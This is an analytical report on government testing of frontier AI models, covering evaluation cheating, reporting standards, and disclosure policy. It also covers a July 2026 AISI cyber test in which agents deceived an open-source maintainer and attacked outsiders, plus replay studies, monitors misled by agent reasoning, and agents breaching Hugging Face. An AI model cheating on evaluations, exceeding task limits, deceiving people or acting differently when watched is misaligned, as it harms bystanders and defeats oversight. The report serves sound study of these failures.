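Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old transcripts and found successful cheating in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of attempts on two public benchmarks. On an internal set of tasks about known software flaws, the figure was 4.8 per cent, because agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw. Cheating at that rate matters more when a model's score is low. If a hypothetical model appeared to succeed in 20 per cent of attempts, cheating would account for almost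 a quarter of its successes.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. This important result was almost meaningless because it depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
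| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as success inflates the result, but counting it as failure may make the result too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. When the figures differ this much, the tester has to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

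### Memorised answers and unfair comparisons

A result may be too high because the model saw the questions or answers during training. The usual sign is that it does much better on old public questions than on new private ones of similar difficulty. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

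Testers can also cause a similar error. If they keep adjusting their instructions until a model does well on a set of questions, the final score partly reflects how well the instructions fit those questions. NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final score. This is hard with a small test. The split would leave only 14 to 21 of AISI's 70 hacking puzzles for the final score, and a model that solved 7 of 14 would have an interval from 23 to 77 per cent. The tester would avoid the first error but get a less precise score, and the only good solution is to write more puzzles.

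To find out whether a practice target was too easy, a reader has to check the description of the test, because the data won't show it. The description should list what a real target would have that the simulated one lacked. For example, AISI reported that Zero Energy had no defender, which nobody could have guessed from 12 successes in 12 runs.

Comparisons with humans need the same care. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, point out that companies have described models as "above human average" without saying which humans they meant. A comparison group can be weak because its members had little time or were answering questions outside their specialism. A virologist may do badly on plant genetics questions that any plant geneticist would find easy. Beating that virologist would show that the model's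 knowledge is broader than any one person's, but not that the model is better than a specialist in either field.

Even when a model outperforms experts in a fair test, the result may overstate the danger if the likely user is a beginner, as the wrong advice given to novices in the Active Site trial showed. Officials should check that the comparison group resembles the people they are worried about.

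### When every strong model passes

A test is *saturated* when it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed every valid run of Zero Energy, so their success rates do not show which is better. Even a model with a true success rate of 90 per cent would complete 12 runs in a row about 28 per cent of the time. METR's estimate of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol has a related problem, because it far exceeds the length up to which METR trusts its tasks.

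The laboratory then needs a harder test, and someone should show that each task can be solved. Human experts should attempt at least some of the tasks to give a reference point for their difficulty. Partial credit can separate models that fail at different points. The laboratory also has to run several older models on the new test to connect its results with the earlier trend. Since a range can take months to build, this work should start while the strongest models are still failing the old test.

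Saturated tests are still useful for some purposes. The two Astra models had similar success rates but still differed in the cost of a successful run. Saturated tests can also show when cheaper or open-weight models reach a level that the leading models passed months earlier.

### How long a reassuring result lasts

"No hazard found" means that one version of a model, with certain tools and a certain amount of computation, did not do something dangerous on a particular date. New models soon make such a result out of date. In late 2023 the best models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5 per cent of the time, and two years later the figure was over 40 per cent, according to AISI. If the best model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 3 hours, and the dangerous task takes an expert 12 hours, the task length has to double twice. That would take a little over nine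 months at AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months.

A finding of low risk can also become outdated without a new model. Someone may write better software for an existing one, or token prices may fall enough to allow attempts that were once too expensive. A test limited to 2.5 million tokens gives little assurance about an attacker who can pay for 50 million. A finding of danger usually stays valid longer, because a model that has done something once can presumably do it again, although defenders may fix the weakness it used.

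Repeating a few old tasks is not enough to show that a reassuring result still holds for a new model. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, even though they did better on average. If a laboratory repeats only one task, a new model might fail it and still be more dangerous overall.

### What a report should state

Testing bodies have begun to agree on what to publish. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members of NAAIMES want reports to explain each test's purpose, describe its methods and uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The network completed its best-practice guide around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members had earlier work to build on,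 since the American institute's report on its 2024 test of o1 already included sections on the design of its agent, the number and cost of attempts, uncertainty and the review of transcripts (US AISI, 2024).

The guide covers only automatically marked tests, and it leaves out agent tests, human uplift studies and how to interpret results. Officials need the most help with these, since cyber ranges are agent tests and interpreting any result is the hard part. NAAIMES plans to work on agents next.

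McCaslin and colleagues, who developed their standard with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, go further on interpretation. They want developers to state which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. If a developer sets the threshold only after seeing the score, it can choose one that the model falls below. They also ask developers to report forecasts of how models will perform in the near future, any serious disagreement among the evaluators, and how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release.

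The table combines items from the two documents with some that follow from the errors described above.

| What to publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date and state of the safeguards | Whether the result applies to the model people now use |
| Success rates at several token limits | Whether the score was still rising |
| Number of attempts and the interval | Whether a difference could be luck |
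| How often the model cheated and how testers scored it | Whether the successes were genuine |
| Any remarks by the model about being tested | Whether it may have behaved differently in real use |
| Who the human participants were, and their time and tools | Whether the comparison was fair |
| What a real target would have that the simulated one lacked | How far the result applies outside the test |
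| The threshold for concern, set before the test | Whether the testers fitted the conclusion to the score |
| Events that would require a new test | How long to rely on the result |

McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving an independent body, such as AISI, any details that are too sensitive to publish, and publishing a statement from that body. This works well when a company reports on its own model, but when AISI is the tester, another member of the network would have to do the checking.

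A report should also name anyone who could have stopped its publication. METR disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Government testers who depend on companies for access should be equally open about the terms of that access.

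## Keeping the test from causing harm

A realistic hacking test gives a capable model good tools and few restrictions, which makes it easier for the model to attack people outside the test. AI agents attacked outsiders during a test at AISI in July 2026. AISI published an account a week after discovering the attacks and a long technical follow-up in October.

### What the agents did

To compare a new cyber range with an older one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

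In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It tried to deceive the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not investigate until three days later, after an alert about unusual data transfers. AISI had nothing designed to watch the agents during a test. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

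AISI found no resulting harm, although some of the actions had limited effects outside the test. It worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. The outcome depended heavily on people being cautious, including the maintainer and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

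| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other five models' clean record is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 34 per cent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so Mythos 5's rate of 21 per cent is a poor guide to how often it would do this elsewhere.

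AISI points out that the models it tested are not available to the public in that form. This is only partly reassuring, because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the filters built into its public model, Fable 5.

### Why it happened

AISI gives several causes. The agents kept looking for ways to complete the task, and some of those ways involved deceiving people, although nobody had told them to. The task was also hard, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI does not think the mistake explains everything, because agents sometimes did the same when they had all the instructions they needed.

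AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had been unclear whether models still needed this instruction after alignment training, which teaches them to act as their developers intend. AISI had also given the agents internet access so they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier, weaker models. AISI says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

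AISI had good reasons to reconsider open internet access just before the incident. On 21 July, it published its findings on how often models cheat in its cyber tests, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company during a test. The agents at AISI began their unsanctioned activity four days later. AISI could probably have suspended open internet access in that time, although it could not have redesigned its testing programme.

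### What the replays found

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. AISI's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the model had simply made a mistake. In the original run, the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise.

During a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions, so the model could not reach anyone. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its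 task.

Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task when it was given about four of the 16 added statements, but with all 16 it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Across ten models and 2,250 replays with different numbers of added statements, agents continued the attack 42 per cent of the time.

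An honest mistake is therefore unlikely. The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", judging the evidence in a way that favored the conclusion that would let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year. Lack of ability does not explain such arguments, because Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Anthropic models did.

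The evidence for what caused this reasoning is weaker. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they had no detailed information about the training. They also relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not show how it reached its decisions.

AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a record of failed attempts, to find out whether the problem was more widespread. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

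| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
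| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but neither result is fully reassuring. Practical obstacles were the main reason GPT-5.5 scored zero, and a more capable model might overcome them. Claude Opus 5.5 may have behaved well partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested. The newer Anthropic models suspected this far more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI therefore cannot say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real.

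One objection is that these challenges really were simulated, so a model that treated them as harmless was right. This is a serious problem for the GPT-6 Astra result, because that model wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated. It matters less for Mythos 5, which wrote more often that the online services were real than simulated.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By then it had made, with support from the NCSC, the three changes it promised in August.

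AISI tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify instead of granting by default. It also introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope as the test runs. Finally, it redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its limits, and added extra checks that the instructions are correct and that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.

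These changes address the causes AISI identified, and the replays show why it could not just add a warning to the instructions. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack reduced the attack rate from 25 in 25 replays to 3 in 25, which would still leave outsiders at risk. The warning might work better in the original instructions than in a summary, where the researchers put it. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, cautions against relying only on instructions or a model's own safeguards. It recommends that testers limit an agent's permissions, use passwords and keys that they can quickly revoke, and practise shutting a test down.

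A live monitor that relies heavily on an agent's written reasoning may be misled by the same bad arguments as the agent. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed an incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. At AISI in July, the warning came from unusual network traffic, which does not depend on the agent's account of its actions.

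Reviewing old tests is useful, but it is slow and can miss incidents. By early August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of models gaining access to outsiders' systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which the company discovered only in August. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

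AISI describes the changes it had made by October as the first phase of continuing work, and it had not yet resumed all of its testing. It is still trying to make its simulations realistic enough to compare models such as GPT-6 Astra fairly with others. AISI said in August that it intended METR to examine the incident independently, but that review was unfinished on 23 October, when AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR. The main analyses published by then came from the body that ran the test and the company that made the model, and both have an interest in how others interpret the incident.

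### Realism against containment

Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. If a government concludes from such a test that a model is harmless, defenders may prepare too late. AISI allowed internet access for this reason, and says the practice was common in the field. But the people who might be harmed by a test with internet access have not agreed to take part, and most will never know about it.

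Testers have less reason to give a model internet access if it succeeds without it. The two Astra models broke into the Zero Energy range with no internet access, and AISI learned a great deal from their success. If they had failed, AISI could not have told whether internet access would have changed the result. A laboratory could start with a sealed test and consider more access only if the model fails and learning whether access would help is important enough to justify the risk.

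| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Closest to what an attacker has | Agents can reach anyone |
| Limited internet access | Agents can still get some outside tools | A permitted website may be full of real people, as GitHub is |
| Sealed range | Agents use real software but cannot reach outsiders if the seal holds | A failure may be due to the missing internet |
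| Simulated responses | Agents' actions have no real effect | Models may notice and behave differently |

A test environment that is meant to be sealed can also be connected to the internet by mistake. This happened through a configuration error in the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, where the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. These tests may have been more dangerous than AISI's in one respect, because nobody knew there was anything to watch for.

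OpenAI's agents caused a more serious breach in July. During a cyber evaluation, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whereas the most serious attempts at AISI failed. OpenAI's agents also compromised accounts on four other online services, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated in August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

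These cases suggest that testers should not depend on a single barrier. AISI (2026) writes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Private laboratories need the same protection as government ones. The Record reports that the incidents have led policymakers to ask who is liable for such harm and what companies must disclose.

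### A discovery or an accident

AISI designed the July test to compare two cyber ranges and measure how well models could attack them. The test revealed a different hazard, that an agent trying to complete an assigned task might attack people who had no part in it. AISI had already studied whether agents could escape a sealed environment and published a benchmark for this in March. In July, however, the agents reached their targets without escaping, by using the access AISI had given them.

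AISI called this "precisely the kind of behaviour" it exists to uncover, and said it had done so in a controlled evaluation. Critics blamed poor test design. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, argued that the summer's incidents revealed flawed evaluations rather than rogue models.

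The critics are right about how the discovery happened. AISI did not plan to look for this behaviour, had no monitoring designed to catch it and learned of it three days after it began. The test also reached strangers, so calling it "controlled" overstates how well it was contained. Discovering a hazard does not by itself excuse the way it was discovered, because a laboratory that studies dangerous things could then excuse almost any accident.

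However, poor test design does not explain the model's conduct. Open access made the attacks possible, but most runs with the same access went as intended. The replays showed Mythos 5 continuing after it had plenty of evidence that its target was a real person. This matters to people who give an agent internet access for ordinary work, even if the agent is less likely to attack anyone when its task is not hacking. AISI's experiments covered only hacking challenges, so they do not show how much lower the risk is in other work.

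AISI could probably have found the same behaviour without endangering anyone, since Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in most of the simulated challenges. AISI built those challenges only after the incident had shown what to look for, but a broad set of simulations with tempting ways to break the rules might have revealed the problem earlier. Unlike a simulation, though, the real incident ruled out the explanation that the model was only acting out a harmless exercise.

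AISI's claim is more convincing about its work after July. Within a week, it published an account of the incident that included its own mistakes, and it then turned the accidental finding into a repeatable test. By 28 September it had used that test on GPT-6 Astra and found that the model attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

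## Passing findings to those who can act on them

The companies that made the models could act on what AISI learned about how agents behaved in its July test. But with a derivative hazard, someone other than the AI developer is often better placed to act. If a model becomes good at breaking into hospital software, the software's maker has to fix the flaws and the hospitals have to install the fixes. If a model becomes good at guiding novices through virology, a company that sells DNA may be able to stop a dangerous order. A testing body therefore has to work out who needs each finding and how much to tell them.

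| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Strengthen safeguards, or delay or restrict the model | Has no control over rivals' models |
| Software maker | Repair a flaw | The repair works only where users install it |
| Organisation that runs the software | Install repairs and disconnect exposed systems | May lack the staff |
| Maker of a biological AI tool | Check who its users are | Cannot recall copies that people already have |
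| DNA company | Refuse a suspicious order | The customer may find a company that does not check |
| Biosecurity officials | Change the rules, or pay for detection and vaccines | Slow |

### What developers have changed

The best-documented changes are in the AI companies' own products. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what CAISI and AISI had found.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws. At first it thought they were useless to attackers because other protections blocked them, but it then found it could bypass those protections by also misleading the AI model. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using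 and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This is a published case of government testers finding flaws that a developer had missed. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the product worked, but it attacked the version already on sale, so this was not quite a pre-deployment test. Under an agreement that covered only testing before release, CAISI might have missed the flaws.

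In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for almost any harmful request. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two met roughly every week until the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others to retrain its filters or correct how it enforced its rules. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished developing the attack.

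Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse its models, and let them continue testing after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched some of the weaknesses they found individually. But it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because it decided that blocking only that attack would leave similar ones open. The restructuring is better evidence than the patches that the testing mattered, because a company does not redesign a system lightly.

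Both accounts come from companies that benefit from seeming cooperative, and neither gives success rates for the same attacks before and after the changes. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorsed them, as did NIST, but the institutes also benefit if the accounts are believed. OpenAI also showed AISI the private reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans accounts. Attackers would get neither advantage, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for them to find.

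All these flaws were in AI products, so repairing them reduces a derivative hazard only indirectly, by making it harder to get dangerous help from one company's models. The effect is larger if other companies copy the repair. Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with NNSA and said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could use it (*Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*). But better safeguards do little about open-weight models, because users can get around the safeguards, as CAISI (2026) notes in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

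### Getting cyber findings to defenders

When a cyber test finds a flaw in real software, the usual practice is to tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. In July 2026 the NSA, CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands published guidance for organisations running such disclosure programmes (NSA, 2026). AI strains this practice because models can now report flaws faster than people can check them.

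To help findings reach those who can act on them, Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs should come first. Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July 2026, twelve days late.

Reports arrive through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can submit one, anonymously if they prefer, and the platform later publishes the flaws and suggested remedies, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). Software sorts the reports before they go to the institute's disclosure team, the CERT Coordination Center, which may work with the makers of the affected products.

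The White House (2026) said at the launch of Gold Eagle that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much Gold Eagle would help. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline immediately, since otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

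Security specialists disagreed about whether Gold Eagle was needed. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirmed reports, removed duplicates and sent each fix to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard was less worried about false reports, because companies had become better at recognising them. He thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Alex Stamos of the AI security firm Corridor saw no need for Gold Eagle and would rebuild CISA instead. Congress had already given CISA the job, but the agency has since lost staff and partnerships.

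The most immediate problem is a shortage of staff. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. If, hypothetically, 200 reports arrived each week and the analysts could handle 150, the backlog after twelve weeks would be 600 reports, or four weeks' work. A store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for thieves, and a longer queue gives them more to steal.

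Gold Eagle also overlaps with three private projects that started at about the same time: Akrites from the Linux Foundation, Athena from Chainguard, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Luta Security adds that no central body can set one order of repairs that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. This is a good argument against letting Gold Eagle set everybody's priorities, but a weaker one against a government service that warns people which flaws foreign spies or criminal gangs are likely to use, since the government may be the only one that knows.

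The order does not explicitly connect the clearinghouse to the government's own tests of AI models. The director of the NSA advises on the clearinghouse and leads the classified benchmarking, but nothing in the order requires the agency to report a software flaw that a model reveals during a test. The order mentions sharing assessments only with AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate". Because the NSA has its own use for such flaws, a written rule would be better than leaving the decision to the agency.

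A test may also show that a model has become much better at hacking in general, without revealing any particular flaw. Defenders then need time with the model more than they need a report about it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public and gave it to a limited group of companies and organisations to look for flaws in software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. About nine weeks later, in June, it released a public version with more safeguards. No law required Anthropic to delay the public release.

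*Defending Cyberspace* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) regards Glasswing as a better model than a state clearinghouse because it lets many organisations find and disclose flaws under norms they already accept. Glasswing also avoids collecting everyone's unfixed flaws in one place. But the company running it decides who gets the head start, and organisations outside the group benefit only if a member fixes software they also use.

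Under the executive order, the government and the developer together choose the early users, or "trusted partners". This involves officials who know which services the country most needs to keep running, but it also lets the government grant or refuse access as a favour. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and public release. If a developer allowed only a few days, partners could find flaws but would have little time to repair them. In March the security firm Mandiant said that repairs were arriving an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit, and users still have to install them.

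Section 2(c) of the order directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But a rural hospital may have nobody who can use such a model well, and it cannot rewrite software it bought from someone else. It would probably gain more if the makers of widely used hospital software had early access to the models and the hospital had help installing the makers' fixes.

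Public guidance, such as the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result, reaches organisations that no programme selects. It costs little to issue and gives attackers almost no help, since it need not reveal how the models broke in, but it protects only the organisations that follow it.

### Why biology has no patch

A software maker can remove a flaw by writing one repair and sending it to millions of computers within hours. A biological weakness remains after someone discovers it, and a vaccine takes months or longer to develop and manufacture, after which people still have to agree to take it. Officials who learn that a model helps with a dangerous biological task can therefore seldom fix the underlying problem. They have to make some other step in the risk chain harder, or prepare to respond to an attack.

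AI developers can respond to findings by strengthening their safeguards, as OpenAI did with AISI, and the makers of biological AI tools can respond by using managed access. Biosecurity officials can use test results to decide where to spend money. For example, if tests showed that AI had made planning much easier but laboratory work only slightly easier, spending more on controlling materials and equipment would make sense. Outsiders cannot tell what British officials and allied governments do with the biological findings AISI gives them.

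The companies that make DNA to order for many laboratories are in an unusually good position to act on test findings. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening happens before a digital design is made into physical DNA, so it works whichever AI model the customer used. It could stop someone who had help from an open-weight model without safeguards, which no AI company can do.

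At the start of 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union had no general law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders. A screening framework the White House issued in 2024 worked through buyers instead, telling federally funded researchers to use companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again proposed tying screening to federal research money. A bill introduced in early 2026 by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require the Commerce Department to make screening compulsory.

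Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place legal duties on companies selling DNA that could be misused. The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

Many of the largest companies screen voluntarily, but screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less, and customers with bad intentions have a reason to seek out that company. A rule that covers only buyers with public funding misses the people who worry officials most, such as terrorists, who are unlikely to have research grants. Requiring sellers by law to screen would deal with both problems within one country, but it wouldn't cover sellers abroad.

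Screening software is also the closest thing biology has to something that can be patched. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the screening programs then in use. They had told the makers of those programs first, and the updated versions caught far more of the redesigned sequences, though not all. The update improved screening but did not make the proteins less dangerous, and it protects only against orders placed with companies that screen. Still, the researchers set a good example by taking a finding about AI to people outside the AI industry who could act on it, and by keeping it confidential until those people had acted.

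### What to publish and what to keep secret

Keeping findings secret can harm people, although governments often discuss it as if it were the cautious choice. It keeps useful information from attackers, but also from those who need it to protect themselves. A hospital that doesn't know what models can do may put off repairs, and an AI company may leave open a weakness that a tester has already found in another company's product.

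AISI publishes many of its results but withholds the details of its tasks. For Zero Energy, it published the number of successful runs, what they cost and the faults in its own set-up. A security manager can act on this information, and it would not help an intruder much. Without the task details, however, readers cannot repeat the test and have to trust AISI about how hard it was.

The United States has been more secretive. On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials, and the instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help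 with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

The pause fitted a pattern. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and that in May the Commerce Department had taken down a web page section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

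Public reports resumed on 17 July, when CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI followed six days later, and NIST has since listed an entry on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. All three are Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes American models for comparison and finds GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI has not resumed publishing reports about leading American models.

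Fear of helping attackers does not explain this pattern well. CAISI told the public that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, even though anyone can download the model and nobody can withdraw it. If that warning does more good than harm, a similar warning about a closed American model should be safer to publish, because the model's maker can still improve its safeguards. The difference may come from the administration's wish to promote American AI. A more innocent explanation is that CAISI can test a downloaded model without anyone's permission, while American companies share theirs under agreements that protect confidential information. But AISI also depends on voluntary agreements, and it has published results on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

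Some of the pressure for openness comes from the president's own party. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd's office argues that open findings help later researchers and strengthen the American AI industry. This argument is more about competition than safety, so it may carry more weight with this administration.

The government has also kept its testing procedure secret. The executive order required a testing framework by 1 August, but in mid-September almost nobody outside the government knew what was in it, according to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The government handed over 132 pages after Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records and sued for them. Marcus described the framework as still only "very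 partly" revealed.

Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify than secrecy about the tests. Knowing the benchmark tasks and the exact threshold could help someone stay below it. But an attacker gains nothing from learning which agency receives a model, how long the agency has to test it, or how a developer can challenge the result. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same reasoning applies to the government's judgements about AI models, which the public must currently accept mostly on such faith.

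Deciding when to publish a flaw is fairly easy if someone can repair it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent within a day of hearing about them, and by September it could describe them in general terms without putting its customers at risk. A biological finding seldom reaches that point. If a model gives useful help with a dangerous task and no one can remove the danger, publishing the details may be as harmful in five years as it is today. Officials will have to keep some of those details secret indefinitely, which makes it more important to publish what they safely can, such as the size of the effect, the groups the testers compared and the kind of step AI made easier.

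## Checking whether testing has found new hazards

Governments have tested frontier models since late 2023, long enough to compare their findings with the hazards people already feared. An official can judge whether any public case revealed a new hazard by asking four questions.

1. Was the hazard new? It counts as new if nobody had publicly described it before the test. A higher score on a known danger is a measurement, not a discovery.
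2. Did the testers find it before release, while the developer could still change or withhold the model?
3. Has anyone confirmed it outside the test, for example in real attacks or by a different method?
4. Did anyone act on it, in a way they would not have done anyway?

A case can be useful even if the answer to one question is no. For instance, measuring a known danger may justify spending money on it. But if testing AI models can reveal dangers in other technologies, the public record should eventually include a case where the answer to all four questions is yes.

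### The joint tests of 2024

The first tests in the record are the joint British and American tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes tested both models and shared their initial findings with each company before release, then published the results two to four weeks after release.

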